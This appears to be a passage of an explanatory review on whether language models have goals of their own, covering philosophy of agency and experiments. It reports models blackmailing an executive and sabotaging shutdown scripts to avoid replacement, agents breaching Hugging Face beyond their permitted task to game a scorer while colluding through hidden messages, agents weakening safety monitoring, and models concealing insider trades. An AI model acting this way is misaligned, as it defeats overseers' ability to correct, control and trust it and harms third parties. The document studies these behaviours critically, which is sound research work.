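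*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a more exact test devised by Ward and colleagues. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is going to happen anyway. Suppose a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If he says one is already on its way and GPT-4 moves on to other advice, it intended to get him to call one. A recorded message that repeated "call an ambulance" would fail the test. Ana's flight agent would pass if it stopped searching when she told it she already had a ticket.

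It is easier to infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we already know roughly what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses in most situations. If a squirrel digs in an empty flowerpot, we can assume that it is hungry and infer that it expects to find a nut. With a language model, we are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs. A chatbot that recommends a bad restaurant may want to help but have its facts wrong, or it may know that the restaurant is bad but want to agree with the user. If a chatbot only talks, we also can't compare its stated beliefs with its actions. An agent gives us more evidence, because it may say that it left a file alone when the log shows that it deleted the file.

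List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, extends Dennett's approach to a property that sounds much more demanding. He proposes that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to think it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List defines a desire as a representation of a state to achieve, or a ranking of such states.
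- **Alternative possibilities.** It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. Without them it wouldn't have acted, and with them it would have acted in the same way in similar circumstances.

Ana's agent does well on causal control, because its search stops if she deletes the note but continues if the airline redesigns its website. List argues that a computer can have alternatives even though the state of its chips determines what it does next, because the chips are only one level of description. If an agent wants a cheap flight and has found two at the same price, those facts don't determine which it will book, even if the exact state of its hardware does. We describe people in the same way, though each of their cells is a mechanism too.

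List treats a good explanation as evidence that a system has these capacities, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He concludes that an AI system has free will to the extent that we can best explain it as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. The agent's goals can still come from someone else, so on this account it could freely pursue a goal that is its own only in the way that the guard's goal is his.

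People use the word "want" largely to explain behaviour, and by this standard many agents want things. But inferring what a system wants from its behaviour becomes less reliable as systems improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with goals its developers would reject may still be helpful, because being helpful serves those goals. Two systems could then behave identically for years while wanting different things, and researchers would have to examine their internal workings to tell them apart.

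### Goals represented inside the system

Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that a desire is a particular kind of internal state. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains that, on this view, the state must carry information, have a meaning, be able to cause things and play a certain role in the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against both this view and interpretationism, looking first for internal representations and then for stable dispositions to act.

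The tests for representation come from five groups of theories. By these tests, an internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein take much of their evidence from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model could predict moves even for boards that no legal game would reach. As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite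 an experiment that gave GPT-3 numerical codes for shades of red, after which it could match codes to shades of blue. As for selection, training keeps the weights that reduce the loss, much as evolution kept the nerve cells that help toads catch flies.

The case that language models represent the world is strong overall, but some of the evidence is less favourable. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that robot vacuum cleaners meet some of the conditions to a small degree, though they think language models do much better.

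Representing the world is different from wanting something from it. Othello-GPT tracks the board, but its training rewarded predicting the next move, not winning. On most theories, a desire also involves a disposition to act. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, a system has both beliefs and desires or neither, and one whose behaviour is too disorganised has neither.

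One doubt is whether a language model can act at all, since it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could pick out a bag of crisps from a kitchen counter and fetch it. Goldstein and Levinstein also think text is enough, because a person who could act only by typing could still want things, and people already do much of their business in text.

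Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of planning in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3 offered more as proposer if it had played the other role first. ChatGPT-4 accepted a smaller share if it had been the proposer first. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can reason about other players. The models could also have picked up the pattern from text about people, who often become more generous after being in the other person's position.

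Coding agents, which plan and revise their work over many steps, are better evidence. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to give the user what they asked for and intends to follow its current plan. However, Goldstein and Levinstein raise three complications. The agent gets its goals from the user's prompt. It starts each session from nothing, so it doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs. And as Millière has argued, the training that makes models well behaved may create only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The agent's apparent goals may then be a mixture of influences from pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user.

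Stored notes largely solve the problem of a model starting from nothing, but the goal in a note is still the user's, and a note doesn't make the model's underlying tendencies more coherent.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. If slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, its outputs are hard to see as different means to a single end. They suggest two replies, both of which have drawbacks.

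One view is that every conversation creates a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with a user on Tuesday wants to win but has no interest in the poem that the user asked for on Monday. This explains why each conversation makes sense by itself. The drawback is that the desires belong to millions of short-lived agents, and the model has no lasting desires of its own.

The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. In that case its inconsistent answers are lies and don't show that it lacks beliefs. This fits the finding that o3 adjusted its code to whatever it believed its grader preferred. But if any inconsistency can be explained as a lie, the theory is hard to test without independent evidence of the goal.

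They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. They expect representationalists to settle this question more easily, because researchers can inspect every part of a network, while interpretationists have much less behaviour to go on than they have for people. Even if researchers could see a representation clearly, it would still be a poor candidate for a desire if it guided behaviour under one wording of a prompt but not another.

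### Keeping several goals in order

A system with perfectly clear internal goals could still fail to be much of an agent if its pursuit of one goal kept undoing its progress on another. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026) that theories of agency have neglected this. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of his friends. He holds back because they would think less of him if he gorged himself. To do this, he has to weigh the two goals fairly consistently. If he put food first at one moment and his reputation first at the next, he might end up with neither.

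Interpretationists attribute goals only where behaviour forms a sensible pattern, so any system they count as having goals is already somewhat coherent. Representationalists have no such guarantee, because a system could represent each of its goals and have an excellent method of pursuing whichever one is active, yet have nothing to keep them in balance. Shea therefore proposes treating mechanisms for coherence as a separate dimension of agency. More sophisticated systems need these mechanisms more, because they have more ways to choose and control their actions and therefore more ways to undermine them. He doesn't require perfect coherence, since human beings are often incoherent too.

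Suppose Ana's assistant has one note to keep her travel cheap and another to make it comfortable. On Monday it pays €60 for a better seat, and on Tuesday it cancels the seat to save money, losing a €20 fee each time it does this. It pursues both goals competently, but it would serve her better if it had only one of them. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to fix this. If Shea is right, making the assistant more reliable would also make it more of an agent.

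Researchers could look for such mechanisms directly. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one. Such a test might be the only way to tell which goal each of the two assistants has, since they behave identically for years.

### Goals that come from the system or matter to it

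Some philosophers would say that none of this makes a goal the system's own. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper *Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents have purposes, which rocks and glaciers lack. But he argues that people impose those purposes from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. In nature, he says, purposes arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that doesn't happen in current AI. He thinks an AI system's purposes are not its own even when it pursues a goal that its developers didn't want.

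Shea doesn't think a system has to be made of living cells to have purposes of its own. He thinks AI systems could develop toward having such purposes, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. He presents this as a choice, because people could instead build ever more powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purposes.

The philosopher Tom Cochrane takes a stricter view in *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026). He begins with Franz Brentano's idea, from the 1870s, that mental states are always about something. Cochrane regards perceiving and thinking as tasks in which we try to pick out some part of the world. A task needs a goal, so he concludes that a system without goals of its own has no mental states.

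Cochrane thinks that AI agents are like thermostats and books, which people use to control temperature and to refer to things, but which have no goals themselves. AI agents can develop surprising sub-goals, but these have no meaning apart from the aims that people set. Similarly, running past a defender in football is pointless unless the player is trying to score, and getting the ball over a line is pointless unless somebody is playing football. On this view, a program would need goals that don't derive from people's aims to count as an agent.

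The o3 result is a problem for that last condition. People at OpenAI chose the training, but as far as anyone knows they didn't want a model that would put its grader's preferences ahead of OpenAI's. No human seems to have intended that goal, so Cochrane needs another reason to say that it isn't the model's own. He argues that real agents have goals because they care about things, as when someone goes to a bakery at lunchtime because they are hungry. He traces this caring to how living things have to keep rebuilding their own bodies to stay alive, and says their mental activity develops out of that process.

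Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion from embodied theories of mind, which hold that minds depend on living, active bodies. A bacterium swimming towards sugar illustrates their three conditions for autonomous agency.

- **Individuality.** An agent is the product of its own activity. The bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, but a language model's activity doesn't produce the model or even directly affect it.
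- **Normativity.** An agent generates its own norms or goals. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Nothing is good or bad for a language model in this way.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the origin and lasting source of its dealings with its surroundings. They judge that language models partly fail this condition.

An always-on agent with a timer comes closer than a chatbot to meeting the interaction condition, but the timer makes no difference to whether it meets the other two.

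A robot body might not make much difference either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that an artificial system may need to learn in the physical world before it has real agency, but that physical interaction alone may not give it an objective of its own. For example, a warehouse robot could lift boxes with nothing at stake for itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have the structure of purposes without having any purposes. They don't conclude from this that it is harmless. They think people who dismiss these systems as mere statistics tend to attribute most of the risk to hype, and so overlook what the systems can do.

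### Whether human desires pass the same test

People didn't choose to get hungry or to enjoy praise. Evolution gave us some of our desires, and our parents, schools and friends gave us many others. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, then perhaps nobody has any goals of their own. Anyone who thinks design rules out agency has to answer this objection. It applies to the sceptic's intuition, described in *Machine Intentions*, that a machine can't act of its own accord because its design completely determines its purpose.

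One reply is that evolution isn't a person, so our hunger doesn't serve anybody else's purpose. But this doesn't cover animals that people have bred. Shepherds deliberately selected dogs that liked to round up sheep, and the urge to herd still seems to belong to the dog. Many parents also set out to make their children kind or ambitious, and we don't usually conclude that the child's kindness is really the parents'.

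List rejects the demand that an agent must have controlled its own formation. Responsibility for breaking a contract, for example, depends on whether the person was able to choose and control their actions at the time. A judge doesn't ask whether they chose everything that shaped their character, since nobody could meet that standard. If this is right for people, it would be unfair to hold training against an AI system that otherwise qualified.

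Others reply that people can examine the goals they were given. A man raised to take over the family farm may decide that he would rather be a nurse. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they care about which of their desires move them to act. On a view like this, the man's ambition is his own because he endorses it. A sceptic can answer that the standards he used to decide also came from somewhere. The view would also imply that sheepdogs and babies have no goals of their own, though they do seem to want things.

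*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes agentic systems as already able to evaluate and revise their own goals. The revisions tend to be modest, though. If Ana's agent stops looking for the cheapest flight because she would probably miss it, the agent has revised one of her goals to serve another.

The reply that appeals to living bodies is stronger than the others because it doesn't depend on what caused the desire. A person's hunger is their own because they will die if they don't eat, whether evolution, a breeder or a laboratory gave it to them. By this standard, Ana's agent has no stake in her flight, since nothing happens to it if she misses her meeting.

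The difficulty is that people want many things that do nothing to keep them alive, such as a complete set of stamps or the summit of a dangerous mountain. A defender can reply, as Cochrane does, that these desires grew out of the processes that keep us alive. But then a desire's history matters again, and it is unclear why training couldn't also produce desires. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection for a similar reason. They note that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but they don't think this difference matters for representation.

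Not all biologists accept this way of contrasting living things with machines either. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, rejects both concepts in his field. If he is right, people could still have goals, but the idea that purposes arise naturally in all living things would need support from philosophy.

A goal can therefore be a system's own even if it came from outside the system. Current models do differ from animals, however, in having nothing at stake. This difference matters most for whether people can harm or wrong an AI system. It matters less for predicting what the system will do, because a goal can guide behaviour for a long time even if the system has no stake in it.

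### Wants that belong to a character

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggests that a chatbot's apparent wants belong to a character the model is playing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says this view is attractive because it lets people keep using everyday psychological words without treating the system as human.

Their best illustration is a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object, but it needn't have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, many characters may fit a conversation so far. If a user asks whether the chatbot minds being switched off, one possible answer comes from a character who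 is afraid and another from one who isn't.

If a language model is playing characters, the instability of its goals is much less puzzling, since a new prompt can bring out a new character. This view leaves open whether there is also an actor with wants of its own. A human actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish throne, but he probably wants applause and his wages. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, allows that, on a generous reading, language models have a few mental states and perform one type of intentional action. A model might then have only something like an actor's aim of keeping the performance going.

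An actor is easiest to distinguish from a character when the performance ends and has no effects outside the theatre. Many current products meet neither condition. Developers train models to present much the same character in every conversation, and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that ChatGPT and Claude seem to have a "quasi-persistent identity". With stored notes, a character can continue its projects from one day to the next, and tools let it act on them.

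A model that is only playing a role can still do harm if software carries out its commands. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person facing a real threat. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) discusses tests in which models use blackmail to protect a goal assigned in their instructions, such as "serving American interests".

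If the character is stable and acts, an interpretationist has no reason to deny that the system has desires, because the character's wants explain its behaviour. A representationalist would check whether the same internal states guide the character from one conversation to the next. For Cochrane, stability makes no difference, because the character still has no life to maintain.

How easily the character can change also matters. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* contrasts deception triggered by particular inputs with a deceptive objective that persists inside a system even when the prompt changes. A developer may be able to remove a harmful character by editing the instructions if they created it, but if training put the character's goals into the weights, new instructions may only change how it talks.

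The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that there is still little evidence about how memory, tools and action affect such questions. Several entries below therefore apply a position's requirements to cases its defenders don't discuss. The bare model has a single conversation without tools or stored notes, while the agent has tools and stored notes.

| Position | What it requires for a goal to be the system's own | Bare model | Agent with memory |
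|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Attributing the goal predicts behaviour well | Yes, at least within a conversation | Yes, and over longer periods |
| List on free will | The best explanation involves goals, alternatives and control, whoever set the goals | Possibly | More likely |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Internal representations and stable dispositions to act | Has representations; desires are an open question | Still open, with better evidence of planning |
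| Shea on coherence | Represented goals, and mechanisms that keep them in balance | Weak, if rewording a prompt changes its priorities | Depends on its design and training |
| Shea on purposes | A purpose that arises as purposes do in living things | No | No, but future systems might |
| Cochrane | Caring that develops from keeping oneself alive | No | No |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Producing itself, setting its own norms and being the source of its interactions | No | No, though a timer helps with the last condition |
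| Role play | An actor with wants beyond those of the character | Wants belong to a character, which may change with the prompt | Wants belong to a character, which may last and act |

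## What experiments and incidents show about wants in current models

If a language model wants something, the want should affect what the model does. The simplest way to look for this effect is to have the model repeatedly choose between two outcomes and check whether its choices are consistent.

### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question described two outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer. The researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed, then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ. They chose these numbers so that the formula

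P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. The function Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If there is no gap the probability is 50%, and if the gap is as large as the combined spread it is 84%.

The formula fits badly if a model's choices are often circular, for example if it picks the parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a holiday and the holiday over the parrot. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of such triples, compared with below 1% for the largest models. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

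Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have developed value systems, including values nobody meant to give them. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

Nobody asked GPT-4o for these exchange rates directly. The researchers fitted a curve for each good, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives or other units. If two goods have the same a, then N₁ units of one are worth as much as N₂ units of the other when

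N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

A rate of ten to one therefore needs a gap between the two b's of only 2.3 times a. The exchange rate grows exponentially with that gap, so a small change in a model's choices can change the rate a lot.

The preferences held up well when Mazeika and colleagues changed only the wording, by translating the questions into seven languages, rephrasing them and putting unrelated text in front of them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They gave five models the same kinds of choice, both as bare questions and as decisions to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

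The study collected more than 1.2 million choices, enough to detect fairly small shifts. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes". Switching from one writing task to another significantly changed the results in 37% of the 300 comparisons. All five models leaned more towards the Global North when they answered the bare question and more towards the Global South when they wrote the video script. In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the categories stayed in broadly the same order, but exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. More capable models seemed more sensitive to the task, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive of the five.

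GPT-4o's ten-to-one exchange rate is weak evidence that it cares more about people in Japan, because the rate describes its answers to only one kind of question. Someone who thinks models have values can reply that people also express themselves differently in a school essay and on Reddit. The video script required the model to speak as the user, so a change there may only show that the model can write for somebody else. But the bare question is also just one context, and a rather unusual one, so it is unclear why it should reveal the model's real values.

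### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

People usually try harder when they stand to get something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do too. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and found them as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues had. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices.

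Next they asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. The researchers compared an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking with one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers ran other comparisons in the same way:

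| First version | Second version | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome that the model ranked high | Outcome that it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging the model to do its best | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Widening the gap between the two outcomes didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

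Simply urging the models to try harder produced better work (second row), so they weren't already doing their best, as a conscientious translator might whichever charity received her fee. The harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring what the prompt said about consequences, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. But this decline isn't clear evidence of a want, because the researchers picked outcomes that safety training had probably taught the models to avoid.

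On the Humean theory, a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it is enough for action. These models had a ranking and were told how to get what they ranked highly, but this made no difference to their work. So their preferences don't seem to be desires, in the sense of states that dispose a system to bring something about. But Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available, and an agent on a long task might behave differently from a model writing a single essay.

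Models do work towards goals that people give them, though often not as hard as they could. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal in their instructions. One kind of task involved building with simulated blocks whose heights the model could measure only roughly. The researchers tested the skills involved separately, such as estimating a height, and worked out how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task. The measure is roughly

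goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random choices) / (score its skills allow − score from random choices).

Suppose random choices produce a 20 cm tower, the model's skills should allow a 40 cm tower, and the model builds a 35 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is then 15/20, or 0.75, because it achieved 15 cm of the possible 20 cm improvement over random choices. A model could fall short by measuring each block once when it could have taken ten measurements.

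Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts changed it only moderately. This consistency is some evidence of a lasting trait, but the trait is persistence with whatever goal the model is given, which a model could have without any goals of its own.

### Threats to replace a model or shut it down

A model's own wants should be easier to see when they conflict with what people want. In 2025, Anthropic published the best-known experiment that sets up such a conflict, *Agentic Misalignment*. The model acted as an assistant with access to a fictional company's email, and its instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.

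Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers then removed parts of the story to see which ones mattered. Either a conflict over the goal or a threat of replacement was enough to lead some models to blackmail, but they almost never did it when neither was present.

The results when the model faced only the threat of replacement are the best evidence here for something like a want to survive. If the model cared only about American competitiveness, it would have had no reason to stop a successor that would pursue the same goal. But the researchers had built the story so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid replacement. Its convenient details, a deadline and an affair, also resemble the set-up of a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers can predict that blackmail comes next.

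Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where its written reasoning stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it stated that the situation was probably a test. This is some evidence that the blackmail wasn't caused by the model realising that nobody would get hurt. However, the researchers didn't control what the model believed, and whatever led it to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

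Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research used a much plainer set-up in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model worked through easy maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. It could disable the shutdown script, although in many versions it was explicitly told not to interfere. Some models sabotaged the script in up to 97% of runs.

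How often models interfered with the shutdown depended heavily on the prompt. They interfered less when the instruction to allow it was clearer and more emphatic, and more when the prompt mentioned self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models, which had also been told to finish the problems, were simply unsure which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence saying that allowing the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped resisting altogether.

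A strong want to survive shouldn't disappear because of one sentence about priorities. The models seem to have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the maths. An operator might still not want this persistence, and may not know in advance which sentence will be needed to prevent it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a "flag". OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw. It had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

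Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a place where they could leave each other messages. It found that 93% of the tasks they later discussed were among those 198.

Staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents were trying to achieve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

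Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task, and they could have stopped there if they had wanted only the flag. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions to the tasks.

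The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version didn't check how an agent had got the flag, so all this work didn't raise their scores.

That mistake is good evidence that the agents wanted to pass. Nothing about the real scorer explains why they continued after they had the flag, but their behavior is easy to explain if they wanted to pass and were wrong about how they would be scored. This aim didn't come from the instructions, which told them to use a particular flaw. The agents tried to make it look as if they had used it. Similarly, later versions of o3 were found to follow whatever they believed their grader rewarded.

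OpenAI's account of the training also fits. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often over time. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and received a high reward for it.

Yakov Shkolnikov takes the opposite view in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He argues that people supplied both the objective, through the prompt, and the scaffold that kept the task going until a fixed stopping point. He regards the breach as strong evidence of capability and of a risk to human control, but not of malicious agency. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in, which suggests that a large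 budget and an impossible task contributed to the behavior.

The agents didn't all pursue their own scores. Some risked failing their task to gather information for the others. A few set up scripts that would report on the scorer after they had submitted an answer and could no longer benefit, and one called this altruistic in its reasoning. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which agents work together on a shared task.

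An agent could change its behavior because of something it read. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission and carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack joined it. A few refused, and one of them called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

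It seems likely that the agents acquired a tendency to satisfy the grader in training, and picked up many of their more specific goals, including the attack itself, from one another's messages. The details are less certain than they look from the numbers, because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, which came to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

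In October 2026, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

### What went wrong in research on ape language

Researchers have been too quick to find human abilities in another kind of mind before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Some people took this as a new name for the swan, but she may just have noticed water and a bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first thought Nim was making sentences. When he studied the videos, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

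In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They argue that it relies on striking anecdotes, describes models in human terms too readily and lacks a clear theory of what it is testing. They want researchers to state hypotheses in advance and include control conditions, which show what a model does when the supposed motive is absent.

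Their criticism applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. A quotation from one agent's reasoning is an anecdote. The blackmail experiment had control conditions, which showed that the threat and the conflict affected the model's behavior. But it didn't have a clear theory of whose goal the model was protecting, so people can still interpret the same results in opposite ways.

### Four mistakes about deception

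Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers can make when a model appears to deceive someone. He illustrates them with experiments on two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Open models let researchers see how probable each answer is before software selects one.

**Deferred commitment** is taking a later report as proof of an earlier decision. Shkolnikov showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and had it reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. They couldn't have come from an earlier choice, because the text and the state of the network up to that point were identical in every run. When the text did contain a choice ("Your secret choice for this game is index 8"), the model gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%.

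This matters for studies that catch a model "changing its story". If a model says 3 when asked early in the game and 7 when asked later, it had no number until it named one, just as it had no object in twenty questions, so the different answers don't show that it lied or changed its mind. When a model gave reasons for its number after naming it, those reasons couldn't have caused the choice, because they came later.

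**Selection misattribution** is assuming that the answer a model gives is the one it favoured. Software usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less likely one. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked whether it recorded more than five warnings. When a model rated the true answer higher, the selection software excluded the false answer in most cases, but where it didn't, the false answer came out about one time in five. The choice of software can therefore hide this kind of error as well as cause it.

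**Utility misattribution** is assuming that a model favours a false answer because it will mislead someone. To test this assumption, Shkolnikov adapted a 2023 experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock-trading agent. The agent received an insider tip, traded on it and then often hid the tip from its manager, Amy. Shkolnikov varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. A model that aims to mislead her should favour hiding the tip more when she doesn't know about it, since hiding it is pointless if she does.

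Both models preferred hiding the tip more when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence that the effect on Amy's beliefs influenced their answers. But most of the difference came from positively worded questions, where it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. With negative wording, it was only 8 points and 1 point. A settled intention to deceive Amy shouldn't depend so much on how the question is worded.

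Shkolnikov also told the agent to maximise its returns, then varied whether hiding the tip would keep the profit or lose it. The instruction made Gemma favour hiding the tip by 12 points when this kept the profit and by 3 points when it lost the profit. The figures for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. An agent that wanted the profit should have become more honest when hiding the tip would lose the profit. The models may have been acting like a greedy trader in a story, without working out what would make money. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models didn't always represent the pay-offs correctly.

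**Emergence misattribution** is assuming that a model came up with a deceptive strategy or objective by itself. Shkolnikov gave some agents a reason to hide the tip, and gave others the same reason plus a tactic, which was to tell Amy that the trade came from public analysis. Adding the tactic increased the preference for hiding the tip by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, beyond the effect of the reason alone.

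The first three are easy to accept as mistakes, and any study of deceptive models should check for them. The fourth depends on a demanding standard for when an objective is the model's own. Shkolnikov says that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective to belong to a model, because the objective could always have come from the prompt or the training data. But everything a language model does comes from its training and its input, so it is hard to see what result could meet that standard. Asking whether the goal persists without the prompt is more useful for predicting a model's behaviour.

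### Unfinished plots and the word "want"

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that neither the blackmail nor the breach shows an AI going rogue. They call language models "plot extenders" because, in their view, a model receives the beginning of a plot and continues it from the inside. They think a model can't step back when a plan keeps failing and consider whether it still makes sense, as a person can, so it carries on with a plot that has become absurd, such as attacking another company to pass a test.

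They also argue that the usual fear of rogue AI is contradictory. The fear is of a system that has general intelligence but carries out an instruction without knowing when to stop, and they argue that a truly general intelligence would question the instruction.

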